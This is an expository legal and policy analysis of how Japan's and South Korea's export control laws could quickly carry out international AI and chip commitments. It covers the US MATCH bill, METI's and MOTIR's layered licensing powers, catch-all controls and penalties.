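# Japanese and South Korean export control law as a fast route for carrying out AI commitments

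## Why would a country use export control law to carry out an AI commitment?

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country and who may receive them. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) licenses exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 (the Foreign Exchange Act). South Korea's Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (MOTIR, or MOTIE in older documents) administers its controls under the Foreign Trade Act. Both governments can add items to their control lists without a vote in parliament.

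When a government promises other governments that it will restrict or monitor some part of AI development, companies don't have to comply until domestic law requires it. A new statute can take years, but export control law already has licensing officers, customs checks and criminal penalties, and a minister can extend it to something new. Japan used its law in 2023 to follow the American controls on chipmaking tools (the machines for lithography, deposition, etching and so on that turn silicon into chips). The South Korean measures that have come to light date from 2024 to 2026, though many people believe that South Korea also acted quickly in 2023.

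### Licences, lists and who writes them

An export licence is a permit for a particular transaction or group of transactions. The exporter tells the ministry what it wants to send, to whom and for what use. Officials then grant the licence, refuse it, or grant it with conditions, such as a promise that the buyer will not resell. Emailing a design file to a foreign customer can also count as an export.

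A control list names the items that need an export licence. Many are dual-use items, meaning goods, programs or technologies with both civilian and military uses. The entries are technical, and whether an item needs a licence often depends on the numbers in them. For example, lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Two of these machines can look alike, but only one needs a licence because it aligns its layers slightly more precisely.

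Control lists always miss some items, so most countries add a catch-all control. It requires an exporter to seek a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows of a worrying end use or end user, or if the ministry has warned it of one. The classic example is an ordinary pump bound for a weapons programme.

In both countries, parliament passes a statute that creates the duty to obtain a licence and sets the purposes and penalties, while the executive decides which items are controlled. In Japan, a Cabinet Order, which the whole cabinet makes, names the broad headings of controlled goods and technologies, and a ministerial ordinance, which one minister makes, sets the technical specifications. In South Korea, a ministerial public notice contains both the licensing rules and the list of "strategic items", the Korean term for goods and technologies that need a licence.

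Four voluntary groups of exporting states coordinate these lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996 and with 42 members, covers conventional arms and dual-use items, including chips and chipmaking tools. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons) and the Missile Technology Control Regime cover the rest. Japan and South Korea belong to all four. Members agree on common lists and write them into their own laws. The groups don't issue licences and can't compel members to act. Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so agreeing on new chip controls there has been difficult since 2022. Governments that wanted such controls have mostly adopted them nationally, in coordination with a few partners. An AI commitment would probably reach METI or MOTIR the same way, through a deal among a few supplier states.

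### What the two countries supply

Japan matters mostly for chipmaking tools and materials. Tokyo Electron makes machines for coating, etching and deposition. Nikon and Canon are the main makers of lithography machines after ASML of the Netherlands. Japanese firms also supply most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography needs. Estimates from the early 2020s put Japan's share at roughly 30 per cent of chipmaking tools and about half of chip materials.

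An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Two South Korean firms, SK hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make nearly all of it. South Korea's semiconductor exports reached $56.4 billion in October 2026, almost half of the country's total exports that month and nearly 260 per cent more than a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026), which reports on a study by the country's central bank. A licence rule on advanced memory would therefore affect an industry that the South Korean economy depends on heavily.

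Other countries' export controls also affect South Korean firms. SK hynix wanted to install American chipmaking tools at its memory plant in Dalian, China, and use the revenue to help pay for a possible $45 billion investment in New York. The US Commerce Department was reluctant to allow it (Lee 2026, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*). Seoul therefore has reason to want a say in how the rules develop, but also to be wary of tightening them.

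### The American demand: the MATCH bill

The most concrete outside pressure is a bill in the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Its sponsors introduced it on April 2, 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22 (AIP, 2026). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that Dutch and Japanese controls don't fully match American ones. Chinese chipmakers have used the gap to import hundreds of older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines and to make advanced chips by exposing each layer several times.

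The bill would set allies a deadline, which was 150 days in the version introduced. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would act alone through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, according to the bill's Senate sponsor (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). Under that rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American software, technology or components.

A fuller text from June, which Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill, shows how the machinery would run:

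- Within 90 days of enactment, US agencies identify the "chokepoint" tools and the Chinese plants that matter most. Talks with allied supplier countries start at once.
- By day 240 the agencies either certify to Congress that every allied supplier has equivalent controls, or list the countries that do not. Equivalent means a licence requirement with a presumption of denial, so that officials refuse unless there is a good reason to approve.
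- Without the certification, the Commerce Secretary must extend American controls to the allied tools themselves. Any controlled American content above zero per cent is enough to bring a foreign product within reach.
- The Secretary may extend the deadline once, by at most 60 days, and only if allied governments are taking verifiable steps under their own laws "as expeditiously as possible".

The same bill would let Washington lift its controls on a country's tools once that country had adopted matching ones, and would require Washington to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules or its licensing practice. This largely explains why a government would use its own export control law. If the bill passed, Tokyo Electron would need government permission to sell the listed tools to China whether or not Japan acted. If Japan adopted matching controls in time, METI would keep the power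 to decide, though American officials would watch how METI used it.

South Korea's position is less clear. The June text defines an allied supplier as a country that produces chokepoint tools, and the agencies would decide which tools and components those are. South Korea would count only if its firms make something on that list. The text also exempts existing plants in China that are owned and run by companies from outside the "countries of concern", at least from its countrywide controls. This exemption seems to cover SK hynix's plant in Dalian, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also reads the bill as letting allied-controlled plants in China keep operating.

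Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. In August, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) had reported that it was one of three chip bills in the Senate's version of the defence bill. On December 3 Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three to the final package. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which also gives the deadline for allies as 150 days. It adds that negotiators had softened the terms on servicing. An earlier draft had banned companies from maintaining restricted tools in China, but they would now be able to do so with American permission. On December 8, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported Senator Ruben Gallego's warning that the bill was too broad and might be delayed until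 the next year.

The loudest objections have come from Europe. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML earns about a fifth of its revenue in China. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. Afterwards the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", and that European controls work and there is "no leakage" (Xinhua, 2026, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*). That doesn't really answer the bill's supporters, who object to sales that Dutch and Japanese rules permit. Europe's stronger argument is about who decides. The Netherlands is not against coordination as such, since it joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on chip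 and AI supply chains, in the same week of June that it was lobbying against the bill (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

### The October 2025 technology agreements

Washington has also made gentler requests, signing a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with each country in late October 2025. The Japanese one, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), does not contain the phrase "export controls", although it is often taken as a promise on them. The two sides intend to ensure "rigorous enforcement of existing protection measures" and to strengthen such measures for critical and sensitive technologies. Export controls are an obvious reading of "protection measures", but research security would fit too. In the same passage, the two governments undertake to promote exports of their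 AI hardware, models and software.

The White House was more direct about the South Korean deal, saying it would mean "strengthening both countries' export controls and enforcement" (quoted in *US signs collaboration agreements with Japan and South Korea*). The two governments have since agreed to set up a working group to implement the deal, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal*. Neither deal is legally binding, as McKenzie (2025) pointed out in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*, and the Japanese memorandum leaves all cooperation to each side's existing legal framework. So although the agreements are decent evidence of what the United States wants, they are weak evidence of what Japan and South Korea have committed to do.

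### Six test obligations

A government might promise to control more than chipmaking tools. The six obligations below cover most of what legislators and researchers have proposed, and each is based on an actual text. Nearly all of those texts are American or European, so for Japan and South Korea they are examples of what a partner might ask for.

1. License exports of chipmaking tools. The MATCH bill is the example.
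2. License exports of AI chips above a performance threshold. The usual yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of those operations. The AI OVERWATCH Act, another of the three American bills, would write existing limits on the most advanced chips into statute; it passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2, according to American Compass, a think tank that supports it. Faisal reports that the version heading for the defence bill would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months.
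3. Verify where exported chips are and who uses them. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism on exported chips that can show whether someone has diverted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could choose among several methods, such as electronic location checks or on-site audits, and that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows the date can move the chips first. The bill also has more to do with location than with use.
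4. License transfers of model weights abroad. The weights are the numbers that a trained AI model consists of, and whoever has them can run the model. The US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025 required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before most of its duties were due to apply.
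5. Control or report foreign remote access to computing. A company that cannot buy a chip can often rent one in a data centre abroad. According to Faisal, the AI OVERWATCH Act also has language aimed at Chinese AI firms that do this.
6. Register, limit or inspect large training runs at home. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once the training of a general-purpose model passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or once it knows that this will happen. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, would go further and cap the size of training runs.

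The list is ordered roughly by how far each item is from what export control law was built for, starting with the closest. A lithography machine physically crosses a border. Tracking a chip after delivery might work as a condition of the export licence. With remote access, the hardware stays where it is and someone abroad uses it. A domestic training run may involve no export at all.

### What counts as fast

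People who say that a government moved quickly on export controls often count from different starting points, so two intervals need to be measured separately. The first runs from the political decision, meaning the first public commitment (such as a joint statement or a minister's announcement), to the draft that the ministry publishes for comment. The second runs from that draft to the day the rule takes effect, when an exporter first needs a licence.

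The first interval, before the formal procedure begins, depends on political will, on talks with industry and allies, and on how long engineers need to settle the specifications. It depends little on the wording of the statute. It is also harder to measure, because governments often decide in private well before they say anything, which makes them look quicker in the public record than they were. The second interval is mostly taken up by the comment period, the formal adoption of the rule and any grace period for exporters. A law that delegates to ministers should save time here compared with one that sends every change to parliament. A ministry that takes a year to act on a decision and then finishes the formal steps in two months is fast only in the second interval.

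An ally facing the MATCH bill would have to fit both into one deadline. Under the June text, it might not see the final list of tools until day 90, which leaves 150 days for drafting, consultation and entry into force, or 210 with the waiver. The April text from the U.S. Congress gave American agencies 60 days to identify the chokepoints, so an ally could have had as little as 90 days if both clocks started at enactment. However, that version named some tools in advance, including DUV immersion lithography, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. A ministry could have begun drafting controls on those tools immediately.

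## How does Japan's Foreign Exchange Act turn a decision into a binding control?

The Foreign Exchange Act contains no list of controlled goods, so to find out whether a machine needs a licence, an exporter has to read four layers of rules: the Act, a Cabinet Order, a ministerial ordinance and METI's circulars. The lower the layer the government can change, the fewer people have to agree to the change.

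### The Act

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passes and amends the Act. Under Article 48, anyone who wants to export specified goods to a specified region needs the METI minister's permission if a Cabinet Order has designated that kind of export. Article 25 covers technology for "designing, manufacturing, or using" specified goods, in the wording of the government's English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (1949).

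Article 25 covers more than exports. A company needs a licence to provide controlled technology in a specified country, and a resident of Japan needs one to provide it to a non-resident affiliated with such a country, even if both are in Tokyo. METI can require licences for taking documents or storage media abroad and for sending the same information electronically from Japan. The article also covers brokers in Japan who arrange sales of certain goods between two foreign countries.

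The Diet amended the Act in 2026, but that amendment deals with screening foreign investment in Japan, according to the Ministry of Finance's *The Act Partially Amending the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (2026).

### Cabinet Orders, ordinances and circulars

The two main Cabinet Orders are the Export Trade Control Order of 1949, which covers goods, and the Foreign Exchange Order of 1980, which covers technology. Each has a table of numbered rows. For example, row 2 covers nuclear items, row 7 electronics and row 8 computers. The rows contain short headings. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) translates the heading for chipmaking tools as "Equipment for manufacturing or testing of semiconductor devices or materials", plus parts and accessories.

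The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the Cabinet's legal office, first checks a draft Cabinet Order. The responsible minister and the prime minister both sign the final text. By convention the Cabinet decides unanimously, so in principle any minister can hold up a new heading.

The METI minister alone signs ministerial ordinances. A 1991 ordinance contains the technical specifications for both goods and technology. Other ordinances cover matters such as the catch-all control. Minister Muto Yoji signed one of these on September 18, 2025, and it took effect three weeks later (METI's *輸出貨物が核兵器等の開発等のために用いられるおそれがある場合を定める省令の一部を改正する省令* (2025)). METI also issues notices, which fill in lists and details that an order or ordinance leaves open.

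The ministry's trade control bureau issues the circulars, which define terms in the ordinance, list the papers applicants must submit, and set the rules for bulk licences, which cover many shipments with one permit. Formally, the circulars are instructions to officials, and Nakagawa and colleagues call them "internal regulations". In practice, exporters follow them too, because officials apply them when reviewing applications.

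Take a lithography machine that uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Article 48 creates the duty to get a licence, and the heading in row 7 brings in chipmaking tools generally. The 2023 ordinance then applied this test to machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more:

wavelength in nanometres × 0.25 ÷ numerical aperture ≤ 45

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. Immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer, reach about 1.35, which gives a result of about 36, so they needed a licence. The best "dry" machines reach about 0.93, which gives about 52, so they did not. In 2024 METI relaxed the rule by adding a second condition, so that a machine needed a licence only if it could also align successive layers to within 2.4 nanometres. A circular explains what "overlay accuracy", the term for this alignment, means in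 the rule. The Center for Information on Security Trade Controls (CISTEC), a Japanese body that advises exporters, goes through these changes item by item in *２０２４年度定例のリスト改正等を含むパブリックコメントが開始* (2025).

Circulars matter more than their low rank suggests, because they determine how burdensome a licence is for each destination. For the tools added to the control list in 2023, Nakagawa and colleagues explain that exporters could ship to the United States and similar countries under a general bulk licence. For China, the only bulk licence was tied to a repeat customer, and any other sale needed its own application. METI can change these rules without amending the control list.

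Japan's Administrative Procedure Act normally requires the government to publish drafts of Cabinet Orders and ordinances and take comments for at least 30 days, with an exception for urgent cases. METI often consults on the orders, ordinances and circulars as one package. Comments can change the drafts. In 2024, for example, CISTEC persuaded METI to replace "assembly" with "electronic assembly" to match the Wassenaar wording.

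The Foreign Exchange Act requires ministers to hear an expert council before they recommend changes to a foreign investment, but it sets no such requirement for export lists. METI has a subcommittee on export controls anyway, and many of the 2025 changes came from the subcommittee's April 2024 report.

METI can refuse or withdraw an individual security licence with fewer formalities than most Japanese permits require, because Article 55-13 of the Act exempts these licences from two chapters of the Administrative Procedure Act. One chapter covers how officials handle applications, and the other covers hearings before they take away a right or permission.

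### Which changes need the Cabinet

If an existing heading covers an item, METI can control it by writing a specification into the ordinance. If no heading covers it, the Cabinet must add one by Cabinet Order before METI can write the specification. In 2023, Japan went from 10 categories of controlled chipmaking tools to 33 without a Cabinet Order because the heading already existed.

The amendments of spring 2025 show how often each case comes up. METI's *外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令等（重要・新興品目等）の改正の概要について* (2025) has a table that sets out, for each item, which legal instruments the government changed. Of the 41 entries, 35 involved no Cabinet Order. METI dealt with them through the ordinance, often with a new definition in a circular. They include nanoimprint lithography machines, wafer inspection tools, masks for extreme-ultraviolet lithography and the advanced chips that matter for AI. The other six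 needed both a Cabinet Order and an ordinance:

- metal 3D printers
- cryogenic cooling equipment
- isotopically separated silicon and germanium
- a high-temperature coating technology for ceramic composites
- iodine pentafluoride
- catalysts and related items for making heavy water

This split depends on how broadly the drafters worded the headings, sometimes decades ago, and has little to do with how dangerous an item is. An ordinance was enough to add dipropylamine, a raw material for chemical weapons, while adding iodine pentafluoride, also a chemical, required Cabinet approval.

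METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（令和4年）* (2022), a set of slides on an earlier round of changes, puts the layers side by side and shows which changes METI can make by ordinance and which need the Cabinet. The heading in row 8 covers computers, their accessories and their parts that meet specifications set by METI, so METI could raise the performance threshold for digital computers from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops by ordinance. A heading in row 7 named the materials of certain semiconductor wafers one by one, so the Cabinet had to amend it before Japan could control gallium oxide and diamond. Removing an item can also need the Cabinet if a heading names it, as happened that year with a lubricant based on fluorinated silicone oil.

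New headings moved about as fast as ordinance changes in 2025. METI consulted on the whole package from January 31 to March 1. The government promulgated the Cabinet Order on March 28 and the ordinance on April 3, and both took effect on May 28. In 2022 the two instruments shared the same dates. A new heading seems to add little time once ministers agree, and the main difficulty is getting that agreement. The government also adds headings less often. CISTEC noted that the 2025 round was the first in three years to change the lists by Cabinet Order.

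The rule helps METI with the first of the six test obligations, licences for chipmaking tools. Almost any complete tool on an American list would fit the heading in row 7, so the minister could act alone to add it.

### The peace and security ground

The minister can control exports under Articles 48(1) and 25(1) only if the Cabinet Order designates them as transactions that would interfere with "the maintenance of international peace and security", a phrase the Act doesn't define. METI relies on this ground mainly to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to prevent build-ups of conventional arms and, in the 2025 amendments, to keep emerging technologies out of military use.

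Neither article requires other countries to agree first. Most changes to the list carry out agreements Japan has made in Wassenaar and the other export control groups, which METI puts into effect through the Cabinet Orders under these articles. But the agreements are not treaties, and METI has also acted without them.

METI has given varying reasons for its controls. In 2023 it said its new tool controls supplemented Wassenaar and took account of other countries' latest measures. CISTEC read this as a hint that Japan was acting on its own. When METI added quantum computers and some scanning electron microscopes in 2024, it pointed out that several countries had already taken similar steps. CISTEC asked whether this was "advance control", a policy of controlling items once technical discussion in the formal groups has matured but before those groups agree. METI replied that the measure was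 consistent with that policy.

An informal deal among a few supplier states can become binding in Japan if the government can connect the item to peace and security, as it has for chipmaking tools. A commitment meant to prevent accidents with civilian AI systems would be harder to connect, although a government could argue that a large enough accident also threatens international security.

Article 1 of the Act also requires controls to be the "minimum necessary", and Article 47 repeats the idea for exports. This standard is vague, but the Act's limits on the grounds for control have mattered in court. In 1969, a Tokyo court ruled that the government had gone beyond the Act's economic purposes when it blocked exports to China.

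### Treaties, peace efforts and cabinet decisions

Three other provisions allow controls for different reasons:

- Article 48(3) covers exports. METI may require approval for particular goods, for particular regions or for particular types of transaction.
- Article 25(6) covers services that residents provide to non-residents, apart from controlled technology. The Act defines a service transaction very broadly, as one "meant to provide labor or a benefit". The same paragraph also covers some trade between foreign countries.
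- Article 52 covers imports.

Japan can use all three to meet its "obligations under a treaty or other international agreement that it has concluded", to contribute to "international efforts towards international peace", or to carry out a special cabinet decision under Article 10. It can also use Articles 48(3) and 52 on economic grounds, such as the sound development of foreign trade.

Article 25(6) is stricter than the other two. When the minister relies on a treaty or on peace efforts, the minister must find that unrestricted transactions would stop Japan from meeting its obligations or making its contribution, and that this would make the Act's purpose difficult to achieve. A treaty about AI services would therefore not be enough by itself if someone could show that it was unrelated to the Act's purpose. However, the purpose in Article 1 includes international peace and security, and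 most proposed AI treaties would have some link to that.

METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order* (2025) lists "executing treaties and other international agreements" as one of the purposes of the ministry's controls. The words "obligations" and "concluded" suggest that the agreement has to be binding. On that reading, the non-binding Technology Prosperity memorandum of October 2025 would not qualify, but a binding AI agreement would, even if its purpose extended beyond weapons.

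The ground of "international efforts" is looser, and Japan has used it to require approval for exports in its sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine. The Foreign Ministry names foreign organisations in a notice, and METI's corresponding notice changes automatically. The Foreign Ministry changed its notice on 21 June 2024, and a ban on exports to one organisation in Uzbekistan took effect on 28 June. The government had to amend the Cabinet Order to extend the scheme to organisations in China, India and Kazakhstan, but the amendment took effect just seven days after promulgation. Once the Cabinet Order and notice are in place, the government can restrict exports to a list of named buyers very quickly.

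One disadvantage of the treaty clauses is that each works through a Cabinet Order, so METI can't start a new treaty-based control by ordinance alone. If an AI agreement required something that already fitted a heading under Article 48(1), METI would probably find it easier to use the peace and security ground instead.

Article 10 lets Japan act without any international agreement. If the Cabinet finds the step "particularly necessary" for peace and security in Japan, it can trigger controls under Articles 48(3), 25(6) and 52, along with restrictions on payments and capital. Japan has used this power against North Korea since 2006. The government must ask the Diet for approval within 20 days of acting, or promptly at the next session if the Diet is not sitting, and must end the measures promptly if the Diet votes against them. This is the only route to a new export control under the Act that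 involves a vote in parliament.

Under Article 69-3, the Foreign Minister may give METI an opinion when this is particularly necessary for a treaty, for international peace efforts or for peace and security, but cannot veto METI's decisions. METI may also ask the Foreign Ministry for information or advice.

### What METI can demand of exporters

METI's fastest general power is in Article 51. If the minister finds a "particularly urgent need", METI can suspend shipments of named goods or to named destinations for up to a month. This requires only a ministerial ordinance and no new heading. The article does not specify whether the minister may repeat the suspension. The power would be useful for stopping a rush of exports while METI prepares a permanent rule, but it would be a poor basis for a lasting commitment.

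METI mostly works through the terms of its licences. Article 67 lets the minister attach conditions to a licence and change them later, as long as they are the minimum necessary. These conditions can be specific. In 2025, METI changed its bulk licence rules to let exporters ship certain controlled machine tools to India, Singapore, the Philippines and Malaysia, provided that each machine carries a device that detects relocation and the exporter obtains a written pledge and files reports. The device requirement is the closest thing in Japanese practice to the location checks that American legislators want for AI chips.

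Article 55-8 lets METI require reports from anyone who is carrying out or has carried out a transaction that the Act covers, and from related persons. METI has used this article to make companies report some technology deals before they sign the contract (CISTEC, 2025). Article 68 lets officials enter offices and factories, look at books and other objects, and question people, but they may not use these inspections as criminal investigations. Inspectors can't simply inspect a customer's data centre abroad, so METI has to rely there on what it made the exporter promise.

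If someone exports listed goods without a licence, METI can ban them from all exports of goods for up to three years, without going to court. It can also stop an individual offender from becoming the officer in charge of the banned business at another company. For many firms such a ban would hurt more than a fine. The criminal penalties vary a lot with the legal basis of the control:

| Offence | Longest prison term | Basic maximum fine, individual | Basic maximum fine, company |
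|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed export of goods or technology related to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | 10 years | ¥30 million | ¥1 billion |
| Unlicensed export of other goods or technology under Article 48(1) or 25(1) | 7 years | ¥20 million | ¥700 million |
| Export or import without an approval under Article 48(3) or 52 | 5 years | ¥10 million | ¥500 million |
| Service without permission under Article 25(6) | 3 years | ¥1 million | ¥1 million |
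| Breach of a condition on a licence under Article 48(1) or 25(1) | 3 years | ¥1 million | ¥1 million |
| Failure to report, or obstruction of an inspection | 6 months | ¥500,000 | ¥500,000 |

The maximum fine can be much higher for valuable goods, up to five times the value of the goods or technology for the first three offences and three times for the next two. A company that sold a ¥10 billion shipment of listed tools without a licence could be fined up to ¥50 billion.

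The table shows a drawback to basing AI controls on a treaty. Breaking a condition on an ordinary security licence is a crime, but in Japanese Law Translation's text, that offence doesn't cover conditions on an approval under Article 48(3) or a permission under Article 25(6). Breaking those conditions carries a civil fine of at most ¥100,000. A government that wanted buyers to keep chips in one place would do much better to attach that requirement to a licence under Article 48(1).

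### The catch-all control

Row 16, the last row, covers most industrial goods and technology not listed in the rows above it. These need a licence only if one of the catch-all triggers applies: the exporter knows the item is likely to go into developing, making or using weapons (the use test), the buyer is involved in such work (the user test), or METI has sent the exporter a warning, known as an "inform" notice.

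Japan introduced the catch-all control for weapons of mass destruction in 2002, and a weaker one for conventional weapons followed. For exports to most countries, including China, the conventional-weapons control applied only if METI sent a notice, so officials had to learn of a suspicious sale before it happened. To change this, the government promulgated a package of Cabinet Orders, ordinances, notices and circulars on April 9, 2025, which took effect on October 9 (METI). CISTEC attributed the six-month wait to the size of the reform and the time exporters would need to prepare.

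For conventional weapons, the triggers changed as follows:

| Destination | Before October 9, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Countries under a UN arms embargo | Use test and METI notice | Use test, user test and METI notice |
| Most other countries, including China | METI notice only | METI notice for all row 16 goods; use and user tests for six groups of goods |
| Group A (trusted countries) | No catch-all control | METI notice |

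The six groups, which METI defines by customs code, are machine tools, radio navigation equipment, integrated circuits, aircraft and their parts, other navigation instruments, and inspection equipment. According to the Tokyo law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025), the exporter has to check the intended use and the end user at the time of shipment. A company that "voluntarily determines" that there is a significant risk must now get a licence in advance (Baker McKenzie, 2025). This moves much of the work from METI to companies, and CISTEC expected their internal checks to grow considerably.

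To help with these checks, METI publishes the Foreign End User List. The version in force since October 9, 2025 names 835 organisations in 15 countries and regions, 87 more than before, and for the first time includes organisations of concern for conventional weapons (METI's *大量破壊兵器等の懸念又は通常兵器の開発等、取引状況等の確認を要する外国・地域所在団体の情報を提供する「外国ユーザーリスト」を改正しました* (2025)). METI stresses that the list is not an embargo, but an exporter must apply for a licence to supply a listed buyer unless it is clear that the goods will not end up in weapons work. A METI circular sets out the questions that decide this, such as whether the order makes sense for the buyer's stated business.

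Group A consists of countries that take part in the international export control groups and enforce their own controls strictly. The Cabinet names them in a list attached to the Export Trade Control Order, so membership can change without a vote in the Diet. Japan removed South Korea in 2019, during a political dispute between the two countries, and restored it in 2023. Until the reform, a shipment of unlisted goods to a Group A country was exempt from the catch-all control, so a buyer in a third country could avoid the control by ordering through a Group A country. METI can now stop such a shipment by sending the exporter a notice, whether the concern is conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. Articles 48(2) and 25(2) provide the authority, since they let METI extend licensing to other destinations when the main controls require it to work. CISTEC called this an epoch-making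 first for the catch-all system.

An inform notice is probably METI's quickest tool for unlisted goods, because it requires no list change or consultation. But it works one exporter at a time and, like the rest of the catch-all control, depends on a link to weapons. If METI learned that a Chinese missile institute was about to receive unlisted Japanese chips, it could require a licence at once. If the buyer were an ordinary AI company planning a very large training run, the catch-all control would not apply unless METI had reason to connect that run with weapons.

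## How does South Korea's Foreign Trade Act make an item "strategic"?

An item becomes strategic in South Korea when MOTIR lists it in an annex to a ministerial public notice. The notice is subordinate only to the Foreign Trade Act, which the National Assembly passes, and a decree under the Act, which the president issues after the cabinet has considered it. Neither the Act nor the decree lists controlled goods, so MOTIR can add an entry without approval from the National Assembly or the cabinet.

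South Korea's system is younger than Japan's. Slides from *The 27th Asian Export Control Seminar* (2020) say the first licensing rules date from 1989 and were then only in the decree. The Act has set out the grounds for licensing since 1992, and the catch-all control followed in 2003.

### The power to designate

Article 19 of the English text of South Korea's *Foreign Trade Act* (2016) requires the minister to designate the goods and technology that need a licence "for maintaining international peace and security as well as national security". The minister must consult the heads of the other agencies concerned, but the article doesn't require their consent. The designation must also follow the principles of the international export control groups named in the decree.

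The Foreign Trade Act's reference to national security gives MOTIR slightly broader grounds for controlling exports than METI has. Article 48(1) of Japan's Foreign Exchange Act mentions only international peace and security, while MOTIR can also argue that an export would endanger South Korea itself.

The Korean power used to be narrower than the Japanese one because it was tied to the export control groups. Japan's METI could add chipmaking tools in 2023 without waiting for Wassenaar, but the older Korean text gave MOTIR no clear basis for doing the same. To copy Japan's controls at once, Seoul would probably have had to read its statute more broadly than the text clearly supported.

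The National Assembly widened the grounds for designating strategic items on January 25, 2024. MOTIR can now also designate items under "multilateral export control cooperation equivalent thereto", according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Jeollyakmuljam Gwalliwon → Muyeok Anbo Gwalliwon' Change*. The amended Act is dated February 20, 2024 (KOCCA's *K-Content Law*, a guide from the state agency for creative content) and took effect six months later.

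It is unclear how far the new wording goes. The South Korean chapter of Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025), by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, describes a follow-up change to the decree as a basis for unilateral controls, and adds that the ministry had made none by August 2025. But the words "multilateral" and "cooperation" suggest that the ministry's discretion is limited. A control agreed among several supplier states should qualify, but one that Seoul devised alone would be harder to defend. The firm seems to accept this in a later bulletin, *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), which attributes the chip controls that MOTIR proposed in July 2026 to the established groups and "comparable multilateral cooperation".

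This is the most important recent change to the Act for AI commitments. A deal among a few supplier states, the kind the MATCH bill is meant to force, now has a fairly natural route into Korean law even if Russia blocks it in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Some article numbers have changed since the 2016 translation. The catch-all licence moved from Article 19(3) to Article 19-3, and the power to revoke licences moved from Article 24-3 to Article 19-7. The designation power appears to remain in Article 19. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy's (2022) contents list still lists special trade measures under Article 5, and lawyers were citing the same number in late 2025.

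### The decree and the notice

The decree deals mostly with procedure. The version of October 8, 2024, whose contents the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy (2024) lists in English, has one article on the export control groups and two on technology and its transfer. Others cover licence applications, conditions, validity periods and exemptions. (Bae, Kim & Lee date the change on unilateral controls to July 2024, but the ministry's list has no amendment between December 2023 and October 2024, so the October decree is probably the one they mean.)

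The notice contains almost everything an exporter needs to look up. According to the law firm Yoon & Yang in Chambers' *International Trade 2026* (2025), Annex 2 lists dual-use items, Annex 3 lists munitions, Annex 2-2 lists goods that need a catch-all licence, and Annex 2-3 contains the exemptions from that licence. Each entry has a control number, such as 3B001.f.1, which refers to lithography machines. The 3 stands for electronics and the B for production and testing equipment.

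The notice therefore does work that Japan divides among several instruments:

| Decision | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the duty to get a licence | Diet, in the Foreign Exchange Act | National Assembly, in the Foreign Trade Act |
| Naming the broad kinds of controlled goods | Cabinet, by Cabinet Order | MOTIR, by public notice |
| Setting technical specifications | METI, by ministerial ordinance | MOTIR, in the same notice |
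| Choosing the trusted countries | Cabinet, by Cabinet Order | MOTIR, in the same notice |
| Detailed rules on paperwork | METI, mostly by circular | MOTIR, in the same notice |

In early 2025 both countries were adding some of the same items. Japan needed a Cabinet Order to add metal 3D printers. South Korea added 3D printing equipment, quantum computers and other items through the 36th amendment to the notice, which took effect on February 28, 2025. The wording of existing headings doesn't limit MOTIR, because it writes the headings too.

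The cabinet might still have a role if an AI agreement created a formal new export control group, because the decree would probably have to name the group. After that single amendment, MOTIR could list the group's items itself.

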